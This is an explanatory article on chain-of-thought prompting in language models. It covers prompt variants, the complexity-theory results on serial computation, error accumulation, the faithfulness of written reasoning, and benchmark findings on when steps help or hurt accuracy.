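# Chain-of-thought prompting: its forms, the order of its steps, and whether the written reasoning produces the answer

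## What step-by-step prompting is and the forms it takes

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way of getting a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The user either asks for the steps or puts worked examples before the question. The model itself does not change. The steps are ordinary text, such as a line of arithmetic, a deduction, or a reason for ruling out an option. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named this text "chain of thought" and showed that it raised the scores of the largest models of the day on multi-step problems. Most current models write such steps without being asked, so the prompt matters less than it did, but how the written steps relate to the answer is still an open question.

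### How a model continues a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one of them, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is the text from which this process starts. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens that follow it, the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

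p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything to its left, including tokens the model has just produced, which is why asking for steps can change the answer. If the answer comes straight after the question, its probability is p(answer | x). If the model first writes some steps z, the probability is p(answer | x, z), which may be very different, for better or worse, since z can contain mistakes. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, make the same point in terms of computation. If the model must give its answer in the first token, it has only a single pass through the network to work it out.

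A demonstration is a solved example that the user places in the prompt before the real question. The terms for how many demonstrations a prompt contains come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains several (for GPT-3, typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit). Demonstrations affect the output only as part of the text the model continues, and the model's weights do not change.

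It is less clear whether a model learns anything from demonstrations. Brown and colleagues left open whether it picks up a new task or recognises one it met in training. Reynolds and McDonell argued for recognition. They tested one version of GPT-3 on French-to-English translation, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. A bare prompt with only the language names and colons, and no demonstrations, scored 33.3, while the GPT-3 paper's format with ten demonstrations scored 27.9. This is only weak support for recognition, because it comes from a single task that nobody could learn from ten sentences, and the GPT-3 paper had also reported 38.3 with sixty-four demonstrations. The bare prompt did worse with one demonstration (27.6) than with none, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

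### One problem under six prompts

The following problem is in the style of PrOntoQA, a logic puzzle generator from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022).

> Every brimp is a tovel. Every tovel is a quandle. No skeff is dorsy. Every quandle is dorsy. Nell is a brimp. True or false: Nell is dorsy.

The invented words keep a model from answering from its knowledge of the world. The five statements before the query are the premises. "Nell is a brimp" is a fact, because it concerns a named individual, and the other four are rules, which connect a class to another class or to a property. Combining a fact with a rule that applies to it gives a new fact. For example, Nell is a brimp and every brimp is a tovel, so Nell is a tovel. Logicians call this inference modus ponens, which in symbols derives g(a) from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)). Each application is one hop. The proof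 that Nell is dorsy takes three hops, through "tovel" and "quandle", so the correct answer is "true".

The proof doesn't use the rule about skeffs, which makes that rule a distractor. Saparov and He found that without distractors InstructGPT, a descendant of GPT-3, got the true-or-false label right almost every time, and they traced this to a shortcut. The property in the query appeared in exactly one rule, so a model only had to check whether that rule affirmed or denied it. With the skeff rule included, one premise affirms "dorsy" and another denies it, so finding the word is no longer enough to determine the label.

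A **direct prompt** is the problem as quoted above, with no request for steps and no example. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning by default replies with only "True" or "False".

**Zero-shot chain of thought.** Here the user adds a request for steps and still shows no example. The best-known version comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, who put the words "Let's think step by step" at the point where the answer would begin, so that the model had to carry on from them. The hoped-for continuation is something like this:

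> Nell is a brimp. Every brimp is a tovel, so Nell is a tovel. Every tovel is a quandle, so Nell is a quandle. Every quandle is dorsy, so Nell is dorsy. The statement is true.

Without an example to set the format, the answer may appear anywhere in the output and in any wording. Kojima and colleagues therefore ran the model twice. The second prompt consisted of the first prompt, the reasoning the model had generated from it, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which left the model little to write except the answer.

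**One-shot and few-shot chain of thought.** The user places a worked example before the problem:

> Every plith is a gorrum. No gorrum is vask. Odo is a plith. True or false: Odo is vask. Odo is a plith. Every plith is a gorrum, so Odo is a gorrum. No gorrum is vask, so Odo is not vask. The answer is false.

The Nell problem comes next, and a model that continues the pattern will write a proof of the same kind and end with "The answer is true." The fixed ending makes a second run unnecessary. A few-shot prompt works the same way but includes several different worked examples. Wei and colleagues mostly used eight, and so did Saparov and He.

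A few-shot prompt does not necessarily include steps. The baseline of Wei and colleagues, which they call standard prompting, also contains demonstrations, but each gives only a question and an answer, such as the plith problem followed immediately by "The answer is false." A gain over that baseline measures what the steps add to the demonstrations. The main baseline of Kojima and colleagues has no demonstrations, so the improvements in the two papers are hard to compare because they are measured against different baselines.

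**Bottom-up prompt.** Some prompts also specify how the model should reason. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Steamroller Problems*, wrote instructions based on the strategies of automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs. Their bottom-up prompt, which follows a method logicians call forward chaining, tells the model to list the rules and facts, compare each rule with the current facts, add any new fact that follows, and repeat until the list contains the query or its negation. For Nell, the list grows from "brimp" to "tovel" to "quandle" to "dorsy". The skeff rule never applies, because Nell never turns out to be a skeff. The result reads much like the zero-shot answer above because models tend to reason in this direction anyway when a user asks for steps.

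**Top-down prompt.** The instructions now begin with the query and work back towards the facts. The other name for this is backward chaining.

> Is Nell dorsy? Every quandle is dorsy, so it is enough to show that Nell is a quandle. Every tovel is a quandle, so it is enough to show that Nell is a tovel. Every brimp is a tovel, so it is enough to show that Nell is a brimp. The premises state that. The statement is true.

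The distractor causes more trouble here than in the bottom-up proof. Two rules concern "dorsy", and the one about skeffs would prove the query false if Nell were a skeff. No premise makes anything a skeff, but someone working backward may have to try that rule to find this out. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the general procedure, using a backward-chaining program built around a language model. The program breaks the goal into sub-goals, and those into further sub-goals, until the facts prove or disprove them or no more rules apply. The outcome can therefore be "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". A separate component checks whether a rule affirms or denies the goal it matches.

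In McGinness and Baumgartner's experiments with GPT models, the direct prompt averaged about 110 tokens, the one-shot prompt about 300 and the two strategy prompts about 500 each. The strategy prompts contain instructions with small illustrations, such as applying "Cats are birds" to "Sam is a cat", but no complete worked problem. The one-shot prompt contains a demonstration that reasons from the facts upward. Comparing accuracy across these prompts therefore means comparing different lengths and types of help as well as different strategies.

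### Where the method came from

People used step-by-step prompting before it had a name. In 2020 users of GPT-3 posted dialogues in which they led the model through mathematics problems one step at a time. Reynolds and McDonell credited those posts and in February 2021 published a version that needed neither a human guide nor an example: "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." (In their printed sample, the model splits f(f(3)) for f(x) = x·x into steps but arrives at 27 instead of 81.) Later that year Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, introduced the scratchpad, a space in which the model writes intermediate results before the answer. To add 29 and 57, it writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, then 86. They taught this mostly by further training on worked text, though they also tried few-shot prompts. A recent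 survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), still separates scratchpads from chains of thought because a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse, but in both cases the store is text that later tokens depend on. In 2022 Wei and colleagues got the steps from demonstrations alone, without further training, and Kojima and colleagues then dropped the demonstrations. The models themselves changed next. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, date this change to between September 2024 and June 2025, when leading developers moved to reasoning models, which they train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

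As a result, newer models may write out steps even when given a direct prompt, which doesn't ask for them. McGinness and Baumgartner gave direct prompts with the same sort of PrOntoQA problem to models from three periods. GPT-4, from their December 2023 group, wrote 2 tokens on average, GPT-4o, from September 2024, wrote 300, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, from June 2025, wrote about 1,800. They attribute GPT-4o's longer answers to training or to hidden instructions from the developer. Comparing a direct prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt therefore shows the effect of writing out steps in older models, but in newer ones it may only compare two ways of wording a question.

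### What "order" can mean

Papers on this subject often report that order matters, and they are not all talking about the same thing. One meaning concerns the premises. The Nell problem could just as well open like this:

> Every quandle is dorsy. Every tovel is a quandle. Every brimp is a tovel.

Reordering the premises of a problem can change a language model's output, because the output depends on the text as a sequence, even though the same conclusions follow from the premises in any order. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) study this effect in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*.

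An experimenter can vary the direction of the steps independently of the order of the premises. Either arrangement of the Nell premises allows a bottom-up proof from "brimp" to "dorsy" or a top-down one.

Step-by-step outputs also differ in where the answer appears. If a model writes "True, because Nell is a brimp and every brimp is a tovel", then by the product formula above, nothing written after "True" can have influenced that word. Reynolds and McDonell warned that text after a premature verdict only rationalises it. When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in their prompts to after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning. With reasoning models, one has to look at the whole output, since a visible reply that opens with the answer may follow a long chain of thought that the user never sees.

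Papers use "bottom-up" and "top-down" in different senses. Saparov and He use them for the order of the premises. Bottom-up premises come in the same order as the steps of the proof, and top-down premises come in reverse. McGinness and Baumgartner use the same words for the direction of the steps. A report that top-down problems are harder could therefore be about either premise order or step direction. Chen and colleagues call premise orders "forward" and "backward", which are easy to confuse with forward and backward chaining. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) uses "top-down" to mean forming an overall picture of a problem before turning to details, with no rules or goals involved. In automated theorem proving, "bottom-up" and "top-down" describe the direction of the steps, and the names "bottom-up prompt" and "top-down prompt" follow that usage.

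### Right answers, valid steps and faithful steps

Suppose a model responds to the Nell problem as follows.

> Nell is a brimp. Every brimp is a skeff. Every skeff is dorsy. So Nell is dorsy. The statement is true.

The answer is right but the argument is wrong, because it uses two rules that aren't in the problem, and the second contradicts it. This can easily happen with true-or-false questions, since guessing gets about half of them right. Questions with an open numerical answer are harder to guess. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, a Google model, had reached the right answer to a school mathematics problem, and found all but two of them sound. On PrOntoQA problems, by contrast, McGinness and Baumgartner's 2024 study found only a low correlation between correct reasoning and correct answers. Some of this difference may depend on how strictly the proofs are marked.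 In Saparov and He's experiments, right answers were a poor indicator of a correct proof when the proof had to show every hop, and a better one when it could skip some.

A model could write the flawless three-hop proof and correctly conclude "true" without the steps having produced the answer. It could have based the answer on some surface feature of the premises, and it might have given the same answer after different steps or none. The text would be the same either way, so checking the proof cannot show whether the steps produced the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Testing for faithfulness requires altering the steps to see whether the answer changes, or examining the network's internal activity. Wei and colleagues thought a chain of thought offered some view of how a model might have reached its answer, but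 noted that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

A proof can also be invalid but faithful. If the model reached "true" by applying its made-up rules about skeffs, the proof accurately records the faulty reasoning behind the answer. That makes it more useful for finding out why the model went wrong than a valid proof that had no bearing on the result.

McGinness and Baumgartner use "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that a response follows the prescribed proof strategy. They list the facts and rules that a proof needs in the order the strategy requires (reversed for top-down) and check whether the response contains them in that order. "Procedure-following" is a clearer name for this property. It depends only on the text, so a response can follow the top-down instructions while its answer comes from some other computation.

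## Why writing out steps can change an answer: results from theory

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks with a fixed stack of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates that list using what the layer below computed for the same token and the ones before it. A layer can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but only after the layer below has finished. A network with 80 layers therefore has at most 80 rounds of computation between the question and the next token, however long the question is.

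Writing a token relaxes this limit. The token is fed back into the first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that the previous pass needed all its layers to compute. The tokens also serve as memory, because every later pass can read them.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and a list of n instructions rearranges them ("swap the first and the third", "move the last to the front"). A model that writes down the new order after each instruction only has to apply one instruction at a time. Without these written steps, it has to combine all n instructions inside its layers before stating the final order. It could merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, but that takes about log₂ n rounds, which exceeds any fixed number of layers as n grows.

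### Problems solvable with no, few and many written tokens

Theorists have made this intuition precise by proving how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how the number of tokens it writes grows with the length of the input. A transformer that writes no tokens before its answer can solve only problems whose work can be done in parallel. Letting it write a number of tokens that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little or nothing. If it can write about as many tokens as the input contains, it can follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the cups. If the number of tokens can grow as any polynomial in the input length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

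Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, gave the most complete version. Let f be the transformer, which takes a string and returns the next token. Running it for k steps on input x means

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot joins strings. CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide after t(n) such steps on inputs of length n. Their main result places it between two classes that computer scientists already knew:

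TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME and SPACE contain the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can decide within a given number of steps or amount of memory. A second upper bound limits the transformer to what a Turing machine can do in roughly t(n)² + n² steps.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates with any number of inputs. A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can decide by reading the input once. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

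| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about n | every regular language, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| about n² | also directed graph connectivity (whether arrows lead from one point to another) |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal's slightly looser bound for logarithmic chains allowed for a small gain, but they knew of no concrete problem where such a chain would help. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August 2026 survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, gives the tighter bound in the table.

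Puzzles like the one about Nell are instances of directed graph connectivity. Each class is a point, each rule "every A is a B" is an arrow from A to B, and the question is whether a path of arrows leads from "brimp" to "dorsy". If rules can have several conditions ("everything that is both a tovel and a skeff is dorsy"), the puzzle becomes Horn-clause satisfiability, one of the hardest problems in P. Most complexity theorists believe that both problems lie outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer can solve arbitrarily large puzzles of either kind without writing a substantial number of tokens.

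In the proof for regular languages, the transformer reads the whole input and then simulates a finite-state machine, writing the machine's current state as a token at each step. To write the next state, it uses attention, the mechanism by which one token's computation draws on earlier tokens, to fetch the next input symbol. It then looks up which state follows from that symbol and the state it has just written. An input of n symbols takes n + 1 steps.

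Simulating a Turing machine is harder because the machine also has a tape, and the transformer has nowhere to store one. Instead, each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

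These tokens encode the states of a machine, so they look nothing like the steps a language model writes. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer of constant size can solve some basic mathematical tasks by writing derivations in ordinary mathematical notation, which is closer to real outputs.

### What the theorems assume

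The first row of the table limits transformers only if the problems it covers lie outside TC⁰, and nobody has proved that. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC⁰ might even equal P. The cups problem is a natural test case, because *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026) notes that if TC⁰ differs from the next class up, NC¹, some regular language is in NC¹ but not in TC⁰. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. This doesn't settle whether the problems lie outside TC⁰. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proof doesn't separate the traditional classes.

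*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the result that doesn't depend on a conjecture. It studies transformers that store every number in a constant number of bits and round after each operation. Without written steps, or with only logarithmically many, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. The cups problem has been proved to be outside AC⁰, but they can solve it with a chain of linear length. More generally, T steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute. The proof avoids the conjecture by assuming a weaker model than Merrill and Sabharwal's, which lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, just enough for the network to represent positions and averages over the whole input.

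Their constructions are also idealised. Each attention head divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the others, and the network normalises its internal numbers in a slightly non-standard way. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists attention type, numerical precision, position encoding and normalisation among the choices that can change results in this field. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit Jiang and colleagues with a 2026 proof that softmax transformers can also simulate any Turing machine, provided the chain can be as long as necessary.

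A model can do serial computation without writing out its steps. A looped transformer, for example, runs the same layers repeatedly on its internal numbers. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. The added power comes from feeding results back into the model, and the proofs don't depend on whether a reader can follow the text.

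### Reasoning before the answer and after it

Feeding results back helps only if the answer comes last, since by the product formula text written after an answer cannot influence it. Let q be the prompt, r the reasoning and a the answer. A model that reasons first draws r from p(r | q) and then a from p(a | q, r). Its overall chance of giving answer a is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

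P(a) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

A model that answers first draws a from p(a | q) and then r from p(r | q, a). Averaging over the reasoning now gives

P(a) = Σᵣ p(a | q) · p(r | q, a) = p(a | q),

because the probabilities of all possible explanations after a given answer add up to 1. The architecture enforces the same thing, since in models that generate text each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

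Either of the two values of P(a) can be the larger. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answering the Nell question directly picks "true" with probability 0.6. When it reasons first, it concludes "true" 99% of the time after a sound proof and 30% of the time after a flawed one. If 90% of its proofs are sound, it answers correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.92. If only 40% are sound, that probability is about 0.58, slightly lower than the 0.6 from answering directly.

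When a prompt asks for the answer first, the explanation can't affect that answer because it comes afterward, but the request for an explanation can, because it is part of the prompt. If the model then gives a different answer partway through the explanation, the text before that second answer can influence it. Experiments that put the answer first therefore need to specify which answer counts.

### How errors add up

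Each written step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. The whole chain is then correct with probability p¹⁰, which is about 0.82 when p = 0.98 and 0.60 when p = 0.95. The chance of a fully correct chain falls below one half at 35 steps when p = 0.98 and at 14 steps when p = 0.95.

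On true-or-false questions, a model can make a mistake in its proof and still guess the right answer. If the model with 95% accuracy per step guesses at random whenever its proof contains a mistake, it answers about 80% of questions correctly, though only 60% of its proofs are correct.

Checking changes the arithmetic considerably. Say the model checks each step, notices a wrong one with probability c, never rejects a right one, and tries again until a step passes. An accepted step is then right with probability

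p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

With c = 0.8, a per-step accuracy of 95% rises to about 99%, and the ten-step chain succeeds 90% of the time instead of 60%. If per-step accuracy starts at 98%, the chain's success rate rises from 82% to 96%. The improvement depends on the check telling good steps from bad. A check that rejects both equally often only makes the output longer, and if a misconception caused the model's mistake, the same misconception may well cause its check to miss it.

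Some mistakes only become apparent several steps later, when the reasoning reaches a dead end and the model has to backtrack, abandoning steps it had already accepted. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) studies a program outside the model that handles this backtracking. A small transformer proposes the next step, and a verifier estimates the chance that the model will reach a valid solution from there. If the estimate has dropped from V to V′, the program undoes the step with probability 1 − V′/V, or with a small minimum probability if that is larger. On bracket-matching tasks and a box-pushing puzzle, this method clearly outperformed the transformer alone.

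They then trained a transformer of the same size on records of these searches to test whether it could backtrack on its own. It performed well below the search program, and more data or longer training didn't help. Larger transformers caught up. A transformer of the original size also caught up when the rule was simply to delete a fixed number of tokens whenever the verifier flagged an error, at least on problems like those in its training data. Models can therefore learn to repair their own chains, but this takes capacity as well as extra tokens. The independence assumption behind p¹⁰ is too pessimistic for a model that has learned to make these repairs.

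### Facts that seldom appear together

Writing out steps helps with many questions that are too short for the limits on serial computation to matter. *Why think step by step?* (2023) offers a different explanation, based on the content of the training data. It starts from the observation that experience is local, meaning that people see things that are close together in space and time. Texts likewise tend to mention related things together. A model can estimate the connection between two things directly if they often occur together. If they rarely do, it may do better to go through a third thing that occurs with both.

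The paper's example is a question about the climate of France's capital. A model might manage to answer directly, but it will probably do better if it first writes that the capital of France is Paris, because it can then draw on the familiar link between Paris and an oceanic climate. If a is the starting point, b the intermediate fact and c the conclusion, the model replaces a poor estimate of p(c | a) with two good ones:

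p(c | a) ≈ Σ_b p(b | a) · p(c | b)

This works when b contains most of the information in a about c. Paris meets this condition because once the model has named the city, the fact that it is France's capital adds nothing about its climate.

On this account, writing out steps should help most when the training data links only neighbouring facts, and little when the facts at the two ends of the chain often appear together in that data. The account applies less directly to the Nell problem, where the words are invented and the prompt supplies every link. Any benefit from locality in that problem would have to come from the familiar form of each small inference.

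### From what is possible to what models do

The positive theorems are proved by construction. Merrill and Sabharwal specify a network that uses its written tokens as a machine's memory, and they caution that this doesn't show that a transformer can learn to use steps effectively. Experiments with small models suggest that it sometimes can. Li and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, but the other three, including a version of the cups problem, seem to require serial work. On those three, transformers without steps either needed many layers or failed, while transformers with steps needed only a few layers. Gai and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 11 and varied how much of the worked solution it learned to write. When it learned to write enough of the solution, it outperformed a model that wrote shorter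 chains but had a verifier to guide its search. However, each of these networks learned from many correct solutions to a single task. A general-purpose model trained on mixed text may use its steps differently or not at all.

The negative theorems do apply to trained models, because training can't take a network past the limits of what its architecture can compute. Assuming the usual conjectures, a model that kept solving cups problems as the lists grew without end would have to do part of the computation through the tokens it wrote, though those tokens might not mean what they appear to mean. The theorems don't support even this conclusion for questions of ordinary size. The pairing method needs only about 20 rounds for a million instructions, and the Nell proof has three hops. None of these theorems rules out that a network with dozens of layers could settle the Nell question in a single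 pass and write out the proof anyway.

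## How much accuracy changes: comparisons across benchmarks

The theorems do not establish how much written steps help real models on questions of ordinary size. Researchers usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They test one model on it with two different prompts and compare the percentages of correct answers. In 2022, a step-by-step prompt could triple a model's score. With models that write steps without being asked, such a prompt often raises or lowers the score by a few percentage points.

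### The first results, from 2022

Wei and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations by hand, each an arithmetic word problem with a step-by-step solution, and used the same eight for nearly all their mathematics benchmarks. The baseline prompt contained only questions and answers. They tested models of many sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers first without steps, then with them. SingleOp problems take one operation, MultiArith problems take several, and GSM8K contains more varied school word problems.

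| Model | Parameters | SingleOp | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13.5 → 3.9 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 4.0 → 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 90.9 → 88.8 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 15.6 → 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 73.2 → 76.2 | 7.6 → 44.9 | 6.5 → 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 41.8 → 46.6 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 87.9 → 85.6 | 7.3 → 73.7 | 9.6 → 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 94.1 → 94.1 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 17.9 → 56.9 |

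With chain-of-thought prompting, the largest version of Google's PaLM narrowly beat the previous GSM8K record of 55%, set by a GPT-3 model further trained on such problems and paired with a separate verifier. On one-step problems, where large models already scored near the maximum, writing out steps barely improved accuracy. Small models tended to write fluent but illogical chains, and many of their outputs never reached an answer.

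In Wei and colleagues' tests, chain-of-thought prompting tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K, although they concluded that the method raises accuracy only at around 100 billion parameters. The necessary size has since fallen, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes partly to developers training models on chains of thought. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects mathematical reasoning, reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model given eight worked examples scored 77.0% on GSM8K. The largest PaLM scored 20 points lower.

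Some of the biggest gains came on toy tasks with symbols. LaMDA's accuracy at joining the last letters of two words rose from 5.8% to 77.5%. Its accuracy at judging whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips rose from 49.0%, no better than guessing, to 99.6%. The demonstrations in the prompt for these tasks show the exact procedure, so the model only has to repeat it with new names. Results on commonsense questions were mixed. The largest PaLM improved from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, but GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

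The choice of demonstrations mattered more on some tasks than on others. Three authors independently wrote solutions to the same eight problems. With these, LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, each more than double its 6.5% without steps. On the coin task, the three authors' demonstrations gave 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two authors failed to write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly.

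Kojima and colleagues ran their main experiments on the OpenAI model that appears above as the largest GPT-3. They also reran Wei and colleagues' prompts on it, so four conditions can be compared directly.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight demonstrations, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstrations | 78.7 | 40.7 |
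| Eight demonstrations with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On GSM8K, adding demonstrations without steps to the direct prompt raised accuracy by 5 points, and adding an instruction to write steps raised it by 30. The two together raised it by 38. Most of the improvement came from writing the steps, but demonstrations added another 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on MultiArith. The demonstrations had to suit the task, however. With demonstrations from CommonsenseQA, the model scored 27.0% on MultiArith, far below its score with the instruction alone. Kojima and colleagues took this as support for the view that a model mostly picks up the repeated format from its demonstrations.

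They also tried sixteen wordings of the instruction on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" did best. Starting the answer with "First," gave 77.3%, Reynolds and McDonell's older sentence about splitting the problem into steps gave 72.2%, and "Let's think" gave 57.5%. Phrases that discouraged reasoning or had nothing to do with it left the model close to its direct-prompt score of 17.7%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. Even sentences with nearly the same meaning could differ by 20 points.

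### Which questions benefit

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, went through 4,642 papers from three conferences that year and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct ones, in a total of 1,218 comparisons. Step-by-step prompts raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics, and 6.9 on logical reasoning, a category that includes PrOntoQA. On everything else, accuracy averaged 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them.

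A survey of published results depends on which tasks other people chose to report, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Writing out steps raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. It helped moderately on ContextHub, which tests formal logic in everyday language, and on murder mysteries that are solved by combining motive, means and opportunity. It made little or no difference on tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. The pattern was the same with few-shot and zero-shot prompts.

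There were exceptions among the 13 datasets that tested knowledge, commonsense or loosely structured reasoning. Of the 182 pairings of a model with one of these datasets, 59 showed significant gains after correction for the large number of tests. Ten of these were on StrategyQA, where gains are not surprising because the questions need breaking down into parts. Another 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, which are collections of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

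To find the source of the MMLU gains, the team split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as those with written steps. The equals sign is a crude but convenient marker of mathematics. It is less useful for deciding beforehand whether to ask for steps, because it may appear only in the model's response.

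A further experiment by Sprague and colleagues suggests why the gains cluster in this way. It separated planning, which turns a word problem into a formal description, from execution, which works through that description to an answer. Models wrote the plan as a Python program for mathematics problems or as formulas for logic problems, then either stated the answer immediately or worked through the plan in steps. In another condition, a Python interpreter or automated solver executed the plan. Answering immediately after planning was usually much less accurate than ordinary chain of thought, so most of the benefit came from execution. External tools were more accurate than chain of thought in most cases.

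This fits the theory of serial computation, since execution is the part where each result depends on the one before. It also explains why a question can have several parts and still not benefit. MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, showed no overall gain. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the individual steps in such questions involve too little calculation or tracking for chain-of-thought to help.

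Even the small average gains elsewhere may overstate the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. A chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, so a fair comparison would give direct prompting the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts. The models may also have been trained on some of the benchmark questions. The study's main safeguard against this was its use of many models and both old and new datasets.

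### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

People sometimes do worse at a task when they put their thinking into words. For instance, describing a face can make it harder to recognise later. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used such findings to look for tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting would make models do worse too. They predicted this would happen where people do worse because of the limits of language or of the generalisations it encourages, since a model that reasons in text should have the same limits.

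One task used 100 artificial grammars, which were small finite-state machines that generate strings of letters. The model saw 15 strings from one machine and had to judge whether a new string came from the same machine. Half the new strings did, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% with a direct prompt to 64.4% when prompted to reason in steps, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. Of the eight models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse.

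This result is compatible with the theory that written steps let a transformer simulate any finite-state machine, because in the proofs of this the network already contains the machine's rules. Here the model has to infer the rules from examples, and if it writes down a wrong rule in its chain of thought, it can then apply that rule consistently.

The most widely quoted figure from the study is a drop of 36.3 points, from GPT-4o's 94.0% on a subset of 440 problems to 57.7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. The two models probably differ in more than their use of reasoning. GPT-4o's 23-point drop is better evidence, because only the prompt changed.

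In a face recognition test, models were given a picture of a person and had to find another picture of that person among five candidates who all fit the same description. All six models that could take several images did worse when they wrote out reasoning steps, though the difference was not significant for one of them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

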